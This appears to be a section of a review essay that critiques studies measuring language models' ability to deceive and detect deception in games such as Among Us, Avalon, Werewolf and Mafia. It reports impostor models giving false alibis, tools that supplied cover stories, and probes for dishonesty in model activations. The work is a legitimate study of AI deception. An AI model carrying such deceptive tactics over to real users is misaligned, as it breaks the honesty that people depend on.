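An impostor can also win by choosing good moments to kill and staying out of sight, which takes planning but little deception. *Hoodwinked* (O'Gara, 2023), a study of an earlier game of this kind, found that the more advanced model was the more effective killer in 18 of 24 comparisons. It suggested that the advantage came from deceiving others during discussions, but wins alone can't confirm that explanation.

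Mirakhor therefore measured what players believed. In 8,718 games of Among Us with 21 models, each player estimated how likely every other player was to be an impostor, before and after each meeting's discussion. An impostor's deception score was the average drop in the crewmates' suspicion of that impostor. A crewmate's detection score was one minus the average squared error of the estimates, so a perfect detector would score 1.

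In games between different models, ratings based on wins correlated at 0.81 with detection scores for crewmates, but at 0.22 with deception scores for impostors. Impostors' ratings correlated more strongly, at 0.47, with a measure that combined kills and survival. Under two other rating systems, the correlation was between 0.4 and 0.5 for detection and 0.2 or lower for deception. These results cast doubt on whether the deception ratings in the 2025 study measured deception.

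When each model played against copies of itself, the average deception score was negative for all 21 models, meaning that impostors were under more suspicion after a discussion than before it. These scores do not establish either part of Mirakhor's conclusion that "detection is solved but deception is not".

Detection scores look high partly because most players are innocent. A crewmate who knows that one of four other players is an impostor, without any evidence about who it is, can give each a probability of 25% and score 0.813. The last column of the table gives the score for suspecting everyone equally in each version of the game.

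| Crewmates | Impostors | Games won by crewmates | Detection score | Score for equal suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 93.5% | 0.871 | 0.813 |
| 5 | 1 | 92.3% | 0.883 | 0.840 |
| 4 | 2 | 45.6% | 0.749 | 0.760 |
| 5 | 2 | 65.2% | 0.776 | 0.778 |

The models did somewhat better than equal suspicion in games with one impostor, but no better in games with two. The last column is calculated as if everyone were still alive. After one death, the figures for the two-impostor games would be 0.750 and 0.760, and the models would still be at best slightly ahead.

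The table also shows that win rates reveal little about the two skills. The same models played both roles in every version, yet with four crewmates, adding a second impostor cut the crewmates' share of wins from 93.5% to 45.6%. Someone comparing win rates would call the models better detectors with one impostor and better deceivers with two.

The impostors could have received negative deception scores even if they lied well, because crewmates also share what they saw in a meeting. If listeners weigh the evidence correctly, an informative discussion will on average raise their suspicion of the real impostor, however good the lies are. Against such listeners, an impostor can at best keep suspicion from rising. In the games between different models, the crewmates' probabilities were close to the true frequencies, so we should expect negative scores. A fairer measure would compare impostors who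 spoke with impostors who stayed silent.

The software also helped players both lie and detect lies. It checked players' claims about where they had been and could tell listeners that it had detected a lie. It gave impostors a menu of cover stories and blocked statements that would expose them. With this filter, 55% of impostors' statements contained a deceptive alibi, compared with 18% without it. Mirakhor added these aids because models otherwise confessed to murders or misremembered where they had been, but the aids make it hard to tell how well a model would lie or detect lies on its own.

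In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski (2026) analysed another 1,100 games of Among Us. Impostors mostly equivocated and told few outright lies. They equivocated more under social pressure, but this rarely helped them win.

Human players could provide the missing common scale, because people and models would face the same rules. If models outdid people as deceivers but not as detectors, the game alone couldn't explain the gap. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) describes the deception half of such a comparison. One fixed language model tries to identify the mafia in transcripts of the party game Mafia, some played by people and some by models, and mafia players who are harder to identify are counted as better deceivers. The detector might find one kind of transcript harder for other reasons, such as writing style. To compare detection, people and models would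 have to try to identify the mafia in the same transcripts.

### Training a detector on Avalon

If models detect deception poorly because they have had little practice, training should help. In the game Avalon, a leader sends a small team on a quest, and each member secretly votes for the quest to pass or fail. One vote to fail makes the quest fail. The evil players know who is evil, while the good players have to work it out from the results and the discussion.

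*AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a corpus of 5,000 statements from 250 games, each with three good players and two evil ones. Language models wrote the dialogue to fit each player's side, skill and assigned tactic, such as sharing evidence or blaming an accuser. One good player, the Investigator, speaks last in each round, and a trace records the reasoning behind the Investigator's statements.

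The trace gives two explanations for the behaviour of each of the other four players, one assuming the player is good and one assuming the player is evil. It also gives a level of suspicion, from minimal to extreme, and what the player seems to believe. If suspicion is strong or extreme, the trace includes a second-order belief, meaning what the player thinks others believe or will believe. It ends with the Investigator's statement and a list of the players the Investigator thinks are evil.

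In one game, a quest by two players fails, and one of them deflects the blame. The Investigator strongly suspects this player and infers that the player expects the confusion to delay an accusation. That expectation is the suspect's second-order belief, so the Investigator is reasoning at depth two when inferring it.

Reserving this step for strong suspects makes sense because a good player is unlikely to try to plant false beliefs. It also saves effort, as the truth default does for people. But simpler evidence may never cast strong suspicion on a skilled liar, and the Investigator will then never consider what that liar wants others to believe.

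Saad and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 225 of the games. One version learned only the traces, while another also learned to name each player's tactic. They tested both on the other 25 games and on 20 games between people. The table shows how often each detector named both evil players and nobody else, with training based on the more successful of two sets of rewards. The last column gives the F1 score over all rounds of the human games, which is higher when a detector names more of the evil players and fewer of the good ones.

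| Detector | New games from the corpus | Human games | F1, human games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace prompt, untrained | 24% | 40% | 0.46 |
| Trace prompt, trained | 64% | 40% | 0.60 |
| Tactic prompt, untrained | 48% | 20% | 0.43 |
| Tactic prompt, trained | 72% | 35% | 0.58 |

Training clearly helped on games like those in the corpus. The best detector solved 18 of the 25, as many as the much larger Claude Opus 5.5 and two more than GPT-5.6 Sol. That detector came from a single training run, but the traces-only detectors improved even more, and their scores after training are averages of three runs.

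The improvement on human games was smaller. The trained detectors identified more of the evil players from round to round, but their final verdicts improved only with the tactic prompt, from 4 correct games to 7. The human games were harder in some ways, with six players and special roles that the corpus leaves out.

The corpus may also have given the detectors a shortcut. Highly skilled good players used only cooperative tactics, and highly skilled evil players used only opportunistic or adversarial ones. A detector could learn how these tactics sound without considering what anyone wanted the Investigator to believe, and this would help less with real people. Both versions learned the second-order beliefs, so comparing them doesn't show whether those beliefs helped. Training a third version on traces without them would show whether they did.

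### When looking suspicious is the plan

Some games make it easier to tell whether a detector is relying on surface cues. In Werewolf, villagers try to vote out the werewolves hidden among them, and they can do well by voting for whoever looks most suspicious. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) adds a Jester, who wins only by being voted out and so tries to look guilty. To see through this, a player needs a depth-two thought such as "the Jester wants us to think they are a werewolf".

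When GPT-4.1 played every role, the villagers won all 11 games without a Jester but only 35% of the games with one. Mittal interprets the drop as a failure to reason about the Jester's goals. Some of the drop would occur even with perfect reasoners, because a good Jester looks just like a werewolf and the villagers lose as soon as they vote the Jester out.

The werewolves' votes are better evidence. Each werewolf knows who the other one is, so any other player who looks very guilty may well be the Jester. Voting that player out could lose the game at once, while waiting carries little risk. Yet GPT-4.1's werewolves voted the Jester out on the first day in 60% to 70% of games.

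Claims about roles can mislead players in a similar way. In *Adversarial Causal Deception Scenarios*, Fritzen, Forney and colleagues describe a Mafia player who confidently claims to be the Detective, a role that can investigate others. A listener who has learned that such claims tend to be true will trust this player, but one who considers motives will realise that a mafia member might make the same claim, or that an innocent player might make it to protect the real Detective.

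### Does the lie depend on the listener?

A language model playing an impostor may produce an alibi such as "I was in Admin fixing the wiring" by working out what the other players will believe. It could also produce a plausible alibi without considering its listeners, because the text that models learn from contains plenty of alibis and denials. Even a successful lie would be weak evidence of deeply nested reasoning, since a deceiver usually needs to think only one step further than the target.

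Researchers can check whether a model relies on learned patterns by changing a familiar problem so that the usual answer is wrong. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe a test in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that this person would expect chocolate, but made mistakes when the bag was transparent. Many such errors disappeared when the prompt stated that the person could see what was inside. A model may therefore fail a changed problem because it misses an ordinary fact, even if it can reason about beliefs.

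Evidence from inside a model doesn't settle the question yet. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained simple classifiers to recognise dishonesty from Phi-4's internal activity, using examples from outside the game Among Us. Given one deceptive and one honest output from the game, the best classifier would rate the deceptive one as more dishonest about 99% of the time. However, the prompt tells each impostor its role, and the researchers acknowledge that the classifiers might be responding to that. Even if the classifiers did detect deception, the model could be deceiving without representing what its listeners believe.

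Better evidence would come from changing only what the listener believes and seeing whether the lie changes as it should. Suppose Green saw the impostor leave Electrical, where there is now a body. The impostor can seem honest by mentioning the visit unprompted if Green thinks the impostor didn't notice her, but the admission is less convincing if she knows the impostor did. An impostor that responds to this difference is using the thought "Green thinks I don't know she saw me", which has depth two.

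Researchers could test a detector by keeping the suspect's words the same and changing what the suspect knows. Suppose Red claims to have been in Admin, where a door log records everyone who enters. If Red knows that the crew can read the log, lying would be foolish, so the claim deserves some trust even before anyone checks. It deserves less if Red doesn't know about the log. To tell these cases apart, the detector has to consider whether Red thinks the crew will know if the claim is false, which is also depth-two reasoning.

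The deception and detection tests should both use unfamiliar settings and ask separately about the basic facts, so that researchers don't mistake forgetting a door log for a failure of theory of mind. Researchers could then compare each model's responses with the best possible responses in each role. This would be fairer than comparing win rates, because both tasks would require the same depth of recursive reasoning and the results wouldn't depend on the number of impostors.
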